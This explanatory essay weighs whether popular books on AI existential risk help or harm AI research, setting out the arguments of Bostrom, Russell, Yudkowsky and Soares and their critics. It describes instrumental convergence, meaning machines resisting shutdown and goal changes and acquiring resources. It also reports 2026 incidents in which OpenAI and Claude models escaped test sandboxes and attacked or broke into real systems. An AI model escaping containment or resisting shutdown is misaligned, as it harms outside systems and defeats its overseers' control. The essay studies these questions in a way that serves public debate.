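# Does public writing about AI risk help or harm AI research?

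## The books, their argument and the researchers they concern

Since 2014, popular books have introduced many readers to the once obscure argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI-risk writing here means these books and the essays and open statements written for the same general audience. AI researchers disagree about how it affects their field. Some credit it with bringing ideas, recruits and money to safety research. Others think it draws attention away from problems that researchers could solve now, or makes the whole field look unserious. This dispute is separate from whether AI will cause a catastrophe, since a researcher can think the danger is real and still think the books are harmful.

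### From essays to bestsellers

The argument is older than the books. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) trace the idea from Good to the writer Vernor Vinge, who raised the possibility of human extinction in 1993. They then trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

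Much of the early material was essays and papers. The online chronology *Timeline of AI safety* lists Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in 2000, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and a 2003 paper in which Bostrom introduced the "paperclip maximizer", a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because its only goal is to make paperclips. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources. Yudkowsky meanwhile wrote posts for Overcoming Bias, a blog started by the economist Robin Hanson in 2006. Those posts became the starting material for LessWrong, a forum that many safety researchers read.

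Bostrom brought these strands together in 2014 in *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. He compared humanity's position beside such a machine to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. The book is more cautious than its reputation suggests. In a 2015 review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage thought it by far the best work on the subject but also "highly tentative", with few concrete proposals for action, and noted that Bostrom expected to have made many mistakes. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, points out that the book does not discuss large language models because Bostrom wrote it before deep learning, the method behind today's systems, became dominant.

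The physicist Max Tegmark wrote *Life 3.0* (2017) for a broader public. In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from the book, Tegmark (2017) wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", a phrase that many later writers have echoed. He split the task ahead into getting an AI to learn human goals, adopt them and keep them.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and co-author of a standard textbook on the subject, criticizes the usual way of designing AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that engineers fix an objective and build a machine to achieve it, although they can hardly ever state an objective completely. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Human Compatible*, he remarked that a person sent to fetch coffee knows not to kill anyone for it. A machine of the standard design has only the objective. Russell would instead build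 machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those are, and learn about them from what people do.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covers AI alongside other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in six, and attributes more than half of that risk to AI. He argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), he advised the few people who care about these risks not to argue against technological progress, since they would probably "just annoy and alienate" those they wanted to persuade.

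Christian (2020), in *The Alignment Problem*, starts with systems already in use, such as software that sorts résumés with a gender bias and algorithms that appear to assess Black and white defendants differently in bail and parole decisions. He treats these failures and the possible existential ones as a single problem, that machines do not do what their makers want. In a summary of the book, Shah, a safety researcher, picks out cases ranging from a dispute over fairness in court risk scores to a faulty reward in the boat-racing game CoastRunners.

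Five years later, Yudkowsky and Soares published the starkest book of the series, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that sufficiently capable AIs will develop goals of their own, that those goals will conflict with ours, and that humans would lose the contest. *AI Ethics*, a page from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, quotes them as limiting this claim to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". They express almost no doubt about that case, though even a sympathetic LessWrong reviewer, in *Book Review*, would add "probably". Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt to development.

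*Obsolete* (Lovely, 2026), the most notable addition of 2026, makes a similar demand from a different political direction. It describes the industry's aim as replacing human labour. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, Lovely recalls looking for milder proposals so that nobody would dismiss him as naive, then deciding that only stopping the project would be enough. He also faults safety researchers for focusing narrowly on technical solutions, because competing companies and rival states would still push one another toward danger even if the technical problem were solved.

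Russell wants a new research programme, Ord wants better institutions, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Lovely want people to stop building advanced AI. Their books probably don't all have the same effect on research.

### The argument they share

Under the differences lies a common line of reasoning. Not every author needs all of it, but in its full form it goes roughly like this:

1. People may one day build a superintelligence. Nothing marks the human brain as the upper limit, and software has advantages that brains lack: engineers can copy it, edit it and give it more memory.
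2. Being intelligent does not fix what a machine aims at. A system could be superb at planning and use all its skill to count grains of sand.
3. Nobody yet knows how to give a machine goals that reliably match what people want.
4. Almost whatever its goal, a capable machine would have reason to keep running, to prevent changes to that goal and to gain resources.
5. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore come into conflict with people, and would win. Researchers have to solve the problem of goals before anyone builds one.

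Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Tegmark's example of a failure is a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible. If the car takes the request literally, the passenger arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters, because the car followed the request without the wishes the passenger had left unstated.

The claim in the fourth step, that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, is called instrumental convergence. Tegmark illustrates it with a game robot whose only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot was not given a goal of survival, but it can't save any more sheep if a bomb destroys it, so it has reason to avoid bombs. It also has reason to explore, since there may be a shorter path to the pasture, and to pick up a potion that makes it faster and a gun to shoot the wolf.

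Bostrom (2012) stated the claim carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*, two years before his book. He wrote that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so *many* intelligent agents would *likely* pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" for this, since people file tax returns to avoid trouble rather than from any urge to do it. He also listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. In *Superintelligence*, he drew a much larger conclusion. Gallow, a philosopher who has tested the thesis with decision theory, quotes it as the claim that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe".

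Each step has its critics. Several early ones went for the speed of the process, which matters because a slow rise would leave time to correct mistakes. Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make further gains. Past a certain point the system itself supplies most of the effort, so each gain adds to the effort behind the next, and growth can become explosive unless the difficulty rises as quickly. Brundage collects three doubts about this. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its later rate of progress. Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills that can't all be improved in one place,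 so a single project was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning pioneer who later became a prominent voice of concern about AI, suggested that growing complexity might keep machines from improving beyond some point, as it may have done with brains.

The authors also disagree with each other. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to preserve its goals. Tegmark is less sure, because a system that understands the world better may find that its old goal makes no sense. For example, a machine built to send souls to heaven might conclude that there are no souls. Russell thinks the fourth step fails for a machine that is unsure what people want. Such a machine would treat someone reaching for its off switch as evidence that it was about to do something they would dislike, so it would have a reason to allow the shutdown. Most of Christian's book would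 hold even if superintelligence were impossible. An objection that defeats one of these books may therefore not apply to another, which critics who attack "the doomers" as a group tend to miss.

### Whose research?

"The research community" can mean at least four groups. Machine-learning (ML) researchers build or study systems that learn from data, whatever they think of the risk. AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially more capable future ones. Some of them run experiments on existing models, while others do conceptual work, using definitions, arguments and thought experiments to reason about systems that may not exist yet. AI ethics researchers study harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation, mostly from systems already in use. Frontier lab staff work at the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google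 DeepMind. The groups overlap, and a safety researcher at Anthropic belongs to three of them. Warnings also come from inside the labs. In September 2026, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

Relations between the ethics and safety groups are poor. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts a talk by the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety. Aaronson had thought months earlier that the two labels were more or less synonymous, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) think the perceived conflict affects how far people working on AI can trust one another and collaborate. They add that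 the tensions had existed for years, and that press coverage, open letters and social media posts made them more visible. Public writing is therefore an aggravating factor at most, and one such work, Christian's book, won praise from both Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of unfair algorithms, and Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of safety research.

The same writing can help one group of researchers and hurt, or at least frighten, another. After *Superintelligence* appeared, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, which helped the few people then doing such work. But in *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about the period around 2015, Tegmark recalls that some AI researchers felt threatened by the warnings and feared losing funding because of them. The demand for a halt divides people more sharply. If governments agreed to it, safety researchers would gain time, but many frontier-lab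 staff would lose the work they were hired for.

### What would count as help or harm

Three outcomes matter most for research: who enters the field, what its members work on, and whether anyone listens to them.

Public writing helps recruitment if it draws capable people into useful research they would not otherwise have done, and harms it if it puts off people who would have contributed. Counting today's safety researchers who credit the books cannot settle which effect is larger, because the count omits the people the books put off, an error known as survivorship bias. The books' effect is also hard to separate from other causes. Burden and colleagues call the attention from *Superintelligence* and from the deep learning revolution together a rallying cry for talent and funding, and it is hard to say how much either would have done alone. Deliberate efforts to recruit people, known as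 field-building, also contribute through courses, fellowships and local groups. Some readers go on to make frontier models more capable, which an employer would count as a gain and many safety researchers would not.

Public writing about AI risk improves research priorities if it moves effort toward problems that are important, neglected and open to progress, and worsens them if it pulls people and money away from more valuable work. One version of the second concern is the distraction argument, which holds that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources from present problems. To show harm, a critic has to show that other work shrank, or grew more slowly than it would have, because a growing field can add one kind of research without cutting another. Claims that a book produced new ideas need similar care. *Human Compatible* made research on machines that accept being switched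 off better known but did not produce it, since Russell and his colleagues had published their main technical results in 2017, two years before the book.

Credibility is researchers' standing with their scientific colleagues, the public and governments. It rises if those audiences come to treat researchers' warnings as informed and act on them sensibly, and falls if they learn to discount those warnings, perhaps even ones about harms that have already happened. It can rise with one audience and fall with another, as when a book's title gets its author onto television but embarrasses a colleague at a conference.

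The dispute has four main positions. Some critics say that writing about AI risk distracts from concrete technical work by turning attention to imagined systems that nobody can yet test. Others say that overstated warnings use up the credibility researchers will need when they have more certain findings to report, whether or not the underlying worry is sound. Defenders reply that some dangers have to be thought through before the systems exist, and that too few people would have done this without public argument. The fourth position is that the warnings helped persuade ambitious people to build powerful AI by telling the world how powerful it could become.

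## The case that the writing distracts from concrete technical work

Most researchers who call AI-risk writing a distraction agree that AI can do harm, but they object to how their field spends its time. Attention, money and talent are limited, so a grant or a career spent on one problem is not available for another. Because no superintelligence exists yet, researchers cannot run experiments to find out whether claims about it are wrong. Attention to such claims therefore displaces work that would make existing systems safer.

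The distraction argument is stronger than dismissing extinction as science fiction. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at several per cent could still accept the argument if they thought researchers could do nothing useful about the risk yet. But whether anyone can test claims about dangerous AI depends on which AI systems exist, so that assumption may be wrong in 2026 even if it was right in 2015. The argument also depends on the writing drawing people and money away from technical work, which critics have asserted more often than they have measured.

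### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the argument its best-known image in 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he told a reporter that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The problem might matter in hundreds of years, he said, but it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". His argument rests mainly on seeing no useful work to do, because a distant problem would still deserve attention if people could make progress on it now.

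Andrew Ng saw no realistic path from the software he was shipping to anything malevolent, and thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. English-to-Chinese translation systems had by then processed nearly all the available parallel text, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. At a symposium in December 2015, he again compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on a distant planet, this time at Alpha Centauri, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). He worried more about jobs, and told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI served to whitewash the problem of job losses.

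Ng's tone changed in 2023, after Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers, that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, but respected the signatories enough to talk to people who disagreed with him. He also cited the view of Christopher Manning, a Stanford researcher on language and AI, that a "large, quiet majority" of the field are busy building useful software, do not share the views of the louder safety crowd, and believe the risks can be mitigated. That December, Ng told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction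 warnings science fiction* that Ng's view was much the same in September 2026.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to put numbers behind the claim that superintelligence is remote. In March 2016 he had the field's main American association, the AAAI, poll 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with long records of significant work. The poll had one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 answers:

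| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Fellows | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years away | 6 | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts thought AI a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same magazine, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni's poll had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted that as evidence that he was not worried. Bostrom had asked about the threat in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely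 bad for humanity. The argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also did not depend on superintelligence being close. Dafoe and Russell added that in 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Etzioni replied briefly and graciously. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, maintained that scientists should judge such claims by data, and left time to settle the rest. Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll could show. The poll does lend some support to Ng's narrower point, though, because if most senior researchers thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, it was fair to ask what anyone should be doing about it in 2016. The answer depends on how long preparation takes and whether early work would be useful, and Etzioni didn't ask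 about either in his poll.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema*, four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gave reasons why it might be safe to wait. They argued that a rogue AI could not cause human extinction without first passing through stages that people would notice. AI depends on people for power, chips and cables. Before it could run without them, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and before it could kill at scale, someone would have to give it weapons. People could step in at any of these points. The researchers grant that a superintelligence might persuade people to build such things for it, but the remedy they propose is work on manipulation by present systems.

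In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the fast.ai website, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) distinguished importance from urgency. They argued that if the people who signed the extinction statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. Since the company heads had not done so, most of the signatories presumably expected runaway AI to need a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. If so, researchers should start with risks they can reduce today, and with things they can "study, understand and control". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan still wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation, but not to dominate it.

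### What time has overtaken

Several of the factual premises no longer hold. Ng's comparison with human translators is out of date, because language models now translate fluently between many languages, write software and carry out long tasks on their own. It is arguable whether this took the "significantly different algorithms" he expected, since today's models use a design that did not exist in 2015 but grew out of the deep learning he was working on then. In May 2023 Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning pioneer and former AAAI president, told VentureBeat that most AI researchers outside deep learning thought industry and the press were "wildly over-reacting" to the apparent fluency and knowledge of language models, which few could say now. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* records warning signs that Etzioni himself once said would come before human-level AI, including fully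 self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models have solved the pronoun puzzles and driverless taxis carry passengers on city streets, but AI has not replaced doctors.

Other premises have held up. None of the 80 fellows who answered Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within ten years, and ten years later there is no machine that beats the best people in practically every field. The automated economy that Richards and colleagues described does not exist either.

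The argument depends most on the premise that nobody can test these worries about AI, and that premise has weakened considerably. As early as 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers mainly at Google and OpenAI, restated some of the worries as problems for ordinary experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers called it the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. The loss of control was limited and the system was not a superintelligence, so the incident can't settle what a much more capable system would do. But researchers can now study models that escape their restrictions, which Ng could not have done in 2015.

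### Distraction from what?

Critics who call AI-risk writing a "distraction" are concerned about at least three kinds of work, and evidence that the writing harms one kind may have no bearing on the others.

Some critics who want more concrete technical work mean ordinary machine learning. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, whose work on translation helped lead to today's language models, complained in VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges 'hero scientist' narrative* that extinction talk was "sucking the air out of the room". He had read the transcript of a Senate hearing on AI and found no proposal for dealing with the immediate harms or using the immediate benefits. He tries to steer his own students toward work with "small but tangible benefits", and was spending half his time on drug design. Manning's quiet majority also fits in this group, as does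 Dietterich, who contrasts warnings that "remain extremely vague" with a research community that "has delivered concrete advances".

This version of the argument needs evidence that the warnings kept people or grants out of useful machine learning. Such evidence looks hard to find in a field that has grown so fast. Even if it were found, readers who believe the warnings might be glad that fewer people were making AI more capable.

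Other critics worry that the writing distracts from engineering-style safety work, which makes existing systems more reliable and easier to check. Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that the focus on existential risk takes visibility and resources from many researchers "who work on safety". Her examples were models that make up facts, models that go out of date, and outside researchers who can't get the access and computing power to audit them. Dietterich made a related point when he declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers about extinction and other outcomes. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that too many of the questions were about how much to worry, and that "we need to fund research to carefully assess each risk and benefit". He was asking for careful research on risk, so his comment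 doesn't support the view that there is nothing yet to research.

The harshest recent statement of this case comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who names the bestsellers by Bostrom and by Yudkowsky and Soares. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that the people he calls doomers are "fabulous at getting publicity" and have raised perhaps a billion dollars, yet none of the safety work they sponsored has produced "a demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem". He is right that this work hasn't solved the core problem, but nobody else has solved it either, so the lack of a solution can't show that the money would have done more good elsewhere.

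Judging this claim requires knowing whether testing, auditing and reliability work within the safety field lost funding to more speculative projects, and whether donors motivated by fear of extinction would have paid for auditing at all. Hooker herself said that existential risk was a "fringe topic" at a leading machine-learning conference that May, and that the few researchers who discussed it felt marginalized. If so, the warnings were not changing what most researchers worked on, and any displacement of technical work had to come through the press, funders and governments.

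The most widely held version of this argument is that the writing distracts from AI ethics research. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been warning of present harms for years. Ng's letter cites the linguist Emily Bender's list of those harms, which ranges from discrimination and surveillance to data theft and labour exploitation. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, likened existential-risk talk to an attack that floods a website with traffic so that nobody else can reach it. In the same VentureBeat article, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said that worry is unlimited but research funding and attention are not, and that the voices drowned out often come from communities already being harmed. Journalists have made the same argument, most recently Lennard (2026)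 in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

Richards and colleagues develop this version furthest. They say that governments pass only so many laws a year, that academics have limited time and attention, and that people take cues from one another about what to focus on. They also give cases where the two concerns conflict. Limits on releasing models openly might help prevent a runaway AI but could make AI companies harder to inspect and monopolies harder to break up. A questionnaire asking scientists how their work bears on extinction might crowd out questions about whether their results are reproducible or their models biased.

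They then claim that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This is the weakest part of a careful essay. If attention is finite, attention to bias also leaves less for extinction, and the claim holds only if fixing present problems also takes care of future ones. Sometimes it may, since research on detecting manipulation by AI, which they support, would serve both purposes. They also object to making extinction a global priority rather than to all research on it.

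Testing the ethics version means comparing news coverage, grants and laws on matters such as bias and surveillance before and after the warnings became prominent. Etzioni's poll doesn't cover any of these. A passage in the European Union's AI Act is one small piece of counter-evidence. Constantin notes that it lists engineering risks of the kind Ng wants to put first alongside the loss of control he dismisses. Legislators can evidently include both in a law, but this doesn't show which one regulators will spend their time on.

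### *Nature* and the low bar

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* backed the distraction argument in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute's extract gives the editors' two main complaints. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists run the conversation while other communities are left out. The editors ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks.

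The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly (2023), who had both led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. That August, the AI researchers Brauner and Chan (2023) similarly called for discussing both, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*.

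The more interesting part of the reply is about the burden of proof. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests a bar at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Without claiming that AI fails this test, he argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have known that it passes, and that leading scientists, including Russell, thought it might not.

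Price's principle helps people decide which risks to keep considering, but it offers much less guidance on how to divide a budget, which was the critics' subject. He accepts that limited money and time force choices, but recommends only a "joined-up approach". The right division depends heavily on the size of the risk. With Ng's figure of one in 10 million and a population of 8 billion, the expected toll is 800 deaths over a century, and a funder could reasonably spend everything on present harms. With a 5% risk, the expected toll is 400 million. The critics therefore need a view about how likely catastrophe is, even when they present their case as one about priorities.

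### The security experts' version

By September 2026, the argument had changed because there were now incidents to argue about. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and had cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason for speaking out. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall asked computer security professionals for their views and reported their case that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

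Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security firm Trail of Bits, said that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". If the immediate danger is AI agents accessing systems they should not, better security is the more attainable place to start. Dinaburg would not predict the future, and he admitted that alignment looks much harder to work on than what he does. In 2023 Dietterich had already named cyberattacks as the greatest risk computers pose, although he was thinking of AI as a tool for designing them.

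Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, goes further, telling Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that the incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked, and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He also called company heads' talk of AI killing everyone "incredibly destructive" for both a frightened public and the industry.

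Critics who make this version of the argument accept that there is something useful to study, but they think it is security engineering, a field with decades of practice, and that talk of extinction draws people away from it. Anthropic's own incidents bear on whether security engineering is enough. In July the company disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it blamed operations more than alignment. After finding a fourth case in September, it gave more weight to the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness, while still saying that the faulty set-ups had made the break-ins possible.

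Better sandboxes would probably have stopped all four. It is less clear how long they would keep stopping more capable agents, and some security experts are less confident than LeCun. Existing defences were built to stop human attackers, who need rest. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, told Hall to imagine 10,000 agents working out together how to get past a barrier. She thought a group that clever and determined would eventually "figure out a way".

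## The case that overstated warnings cost researchers their credibility

Many critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* believe that AI might kill everyone and that there is useful work to do about it now, but wish that somebody else were explaining this to the public. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligence. Kelsey Piper wrote in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that companies trying to build it are "gambling with the fate of humanity". Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who posts as Buck, thought the first two parts of the book were the best available introduction for a general audience. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he happily recommended the book but rejected its thesis. All three think that Yudkowsky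 and Soares claim more than they show, and some critics fear that this will damage other researchers' credibility.

### How one book could discredit a field

Hardly anyone outside AI reads its technical papers. People learn about the subject from whatever gets the most attention, and if that seems weak or extreme to them, they may dismiss careful work they have never seen.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to answer critics who tell them their work will destroy the world. They run Mechanize, a company that automates work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They found no argument shared by the whole AI safety community, so they replied to the book because it "comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom". They judged the book's case a poor basis for public policy. Their essay does not discuss researchers like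 Buck, who think the danger is real but reject the book's certainty.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a costlier example in a comment on Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The year before, he had urged someone rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety to start funding it. The person already took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously. But they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea that would never happen, and hearing about it annoyed them. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was a big factor.

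That was one conversation, about an article that came before the book, and MacAskill was guessing at the cause. He describes himself as fairly agnostic about whether Yudkowsky and Soares do more harm than good. Still, the story suggests that a text can put off even people who share its main worry by making a whole field sound like a single demand. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a milder case. The 2023 extinction statement had made the reviewer eager for a detailed account of how modern AI works and why experts worry, but the book turned out not to be one.

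Reviewers often object to the book's claims and its tactics in the same paragraph, but these are separate complaints. Objections to the claims don't depend on how many people bought the book, and objections to the tactics would hold even if the thesis were correct.

### More certainty than the argument supports

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) thinks they have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, or what will happen in the world before such a system exists. He recalls Yudkowsky telling the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, and calls such confidence premature.

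Piper found that the book defends three of its premises at length and barely defends two others. One of those two is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals of its own. If that is wrong, people could have a much better ChatGPT that helps to cure cancer and never plots anything. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. She concluded that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states".

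Buck was more specific about the overstatement. Yudkowsky and Soares often limit their thesis to superintelligence built with techniques like today's, and he has a good deal of sympathy for that version. But they also frequently state or imply the thesis without that limit, which requires the further claim that nothing likely to change before superintelligence arrives will alter the outcome. By then, powerful AIs that fall short of superintelligence may have been around for years, and researchers may have had much more practice with systems that misbehave. He found almost nothing about this in the book.

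Collier traced the gap to fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump rapidly from below human ability to far above it. She found two sentences on it, in the introduction. Yet the authors say that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". That claim is hard to defend if progress is continuous, because researchers could then learn from their mistakes on weaker systems. She thinks such details matter because they lead to different plans. People who expect a single AI to leap ahead will want strict control of chips, while those who expect a gradual rise will want to study existing systems.

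Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her review, denied that his argument depends on fast takeoff. Bensinger sides with him, and thinks slower progress would help no more than giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold.

An AI that doesn't share human goals wouldn't necessarily kill every human. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, asked why people keep monkeys around if superior intelligence leads so surely to extermination. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes up a similar question. It says that the remaining horses survive because people like them, and that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. A collapse on that scale would be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but it would leave survivors, so the answer supports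 "catastrophe" better than "everyone dies".

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that extinction is "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, but add that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They mean it as a warning, like one given to a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. That is a fair way to read a title, but it does not answer Buck, who objected to the text.

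Bensinger also tried to shift the burden of proof to the optimists. He argued that they need several things to go right, and that it is hard to be more than 90% sure of them all together, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that a 10% chance of ruin is not the book's claim. In the same discussion, Buck agreed that the weaker claims matter for decisions, but said that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to centre the book on a much stronger one. The charge of overstatement is about the book's accuracy, and it largely stands. A reader can accept it and still want to stop the companies, as Piper does.

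### Parables in place of evidence

In the chapter with the main argument for expecting misaligned AI, Barnett and colleagues counted roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens observing Earth and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, Galvanic, and its AI, Mink. They found "effectively zero empirical research" there on whether models trained by current methods have alien motives.

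*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines a company, Galvanic, that trains an AI called Mink to keep users chatting. Scott Alexander summarises the possible outcomes in his largely admiring review. In the simplest, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat around the clock with constant delight. In others, it prefers artificial partners and kills everyone, or comes to like strings of nonsense more than conversation. The story is meant to show that what an AI ends up wanting may be further from its training target than common sense would suggest, much as evolution favoured reproduction and produced people who use contraception. It explains that claim well but isn't evidence for it.

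A second AI, Sable, takes over the world across three chapters, helped by a new technique that makes it much smarter when its makers run it on more chips at once. Alexander knew of no technique like this. He wrote that the authors should defend it if they think it likely, and that if they don't, it is hard to see why they included it except to "rig the game in their favor".

Kraus objected that the world around Sable doesn't change as AI improves. At the start of the story Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI regulation. The European Union already had its AI Act when Kraus wrote, and labs have since run tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. He was right that the world would change, though the attack reflects poorly on the testing.

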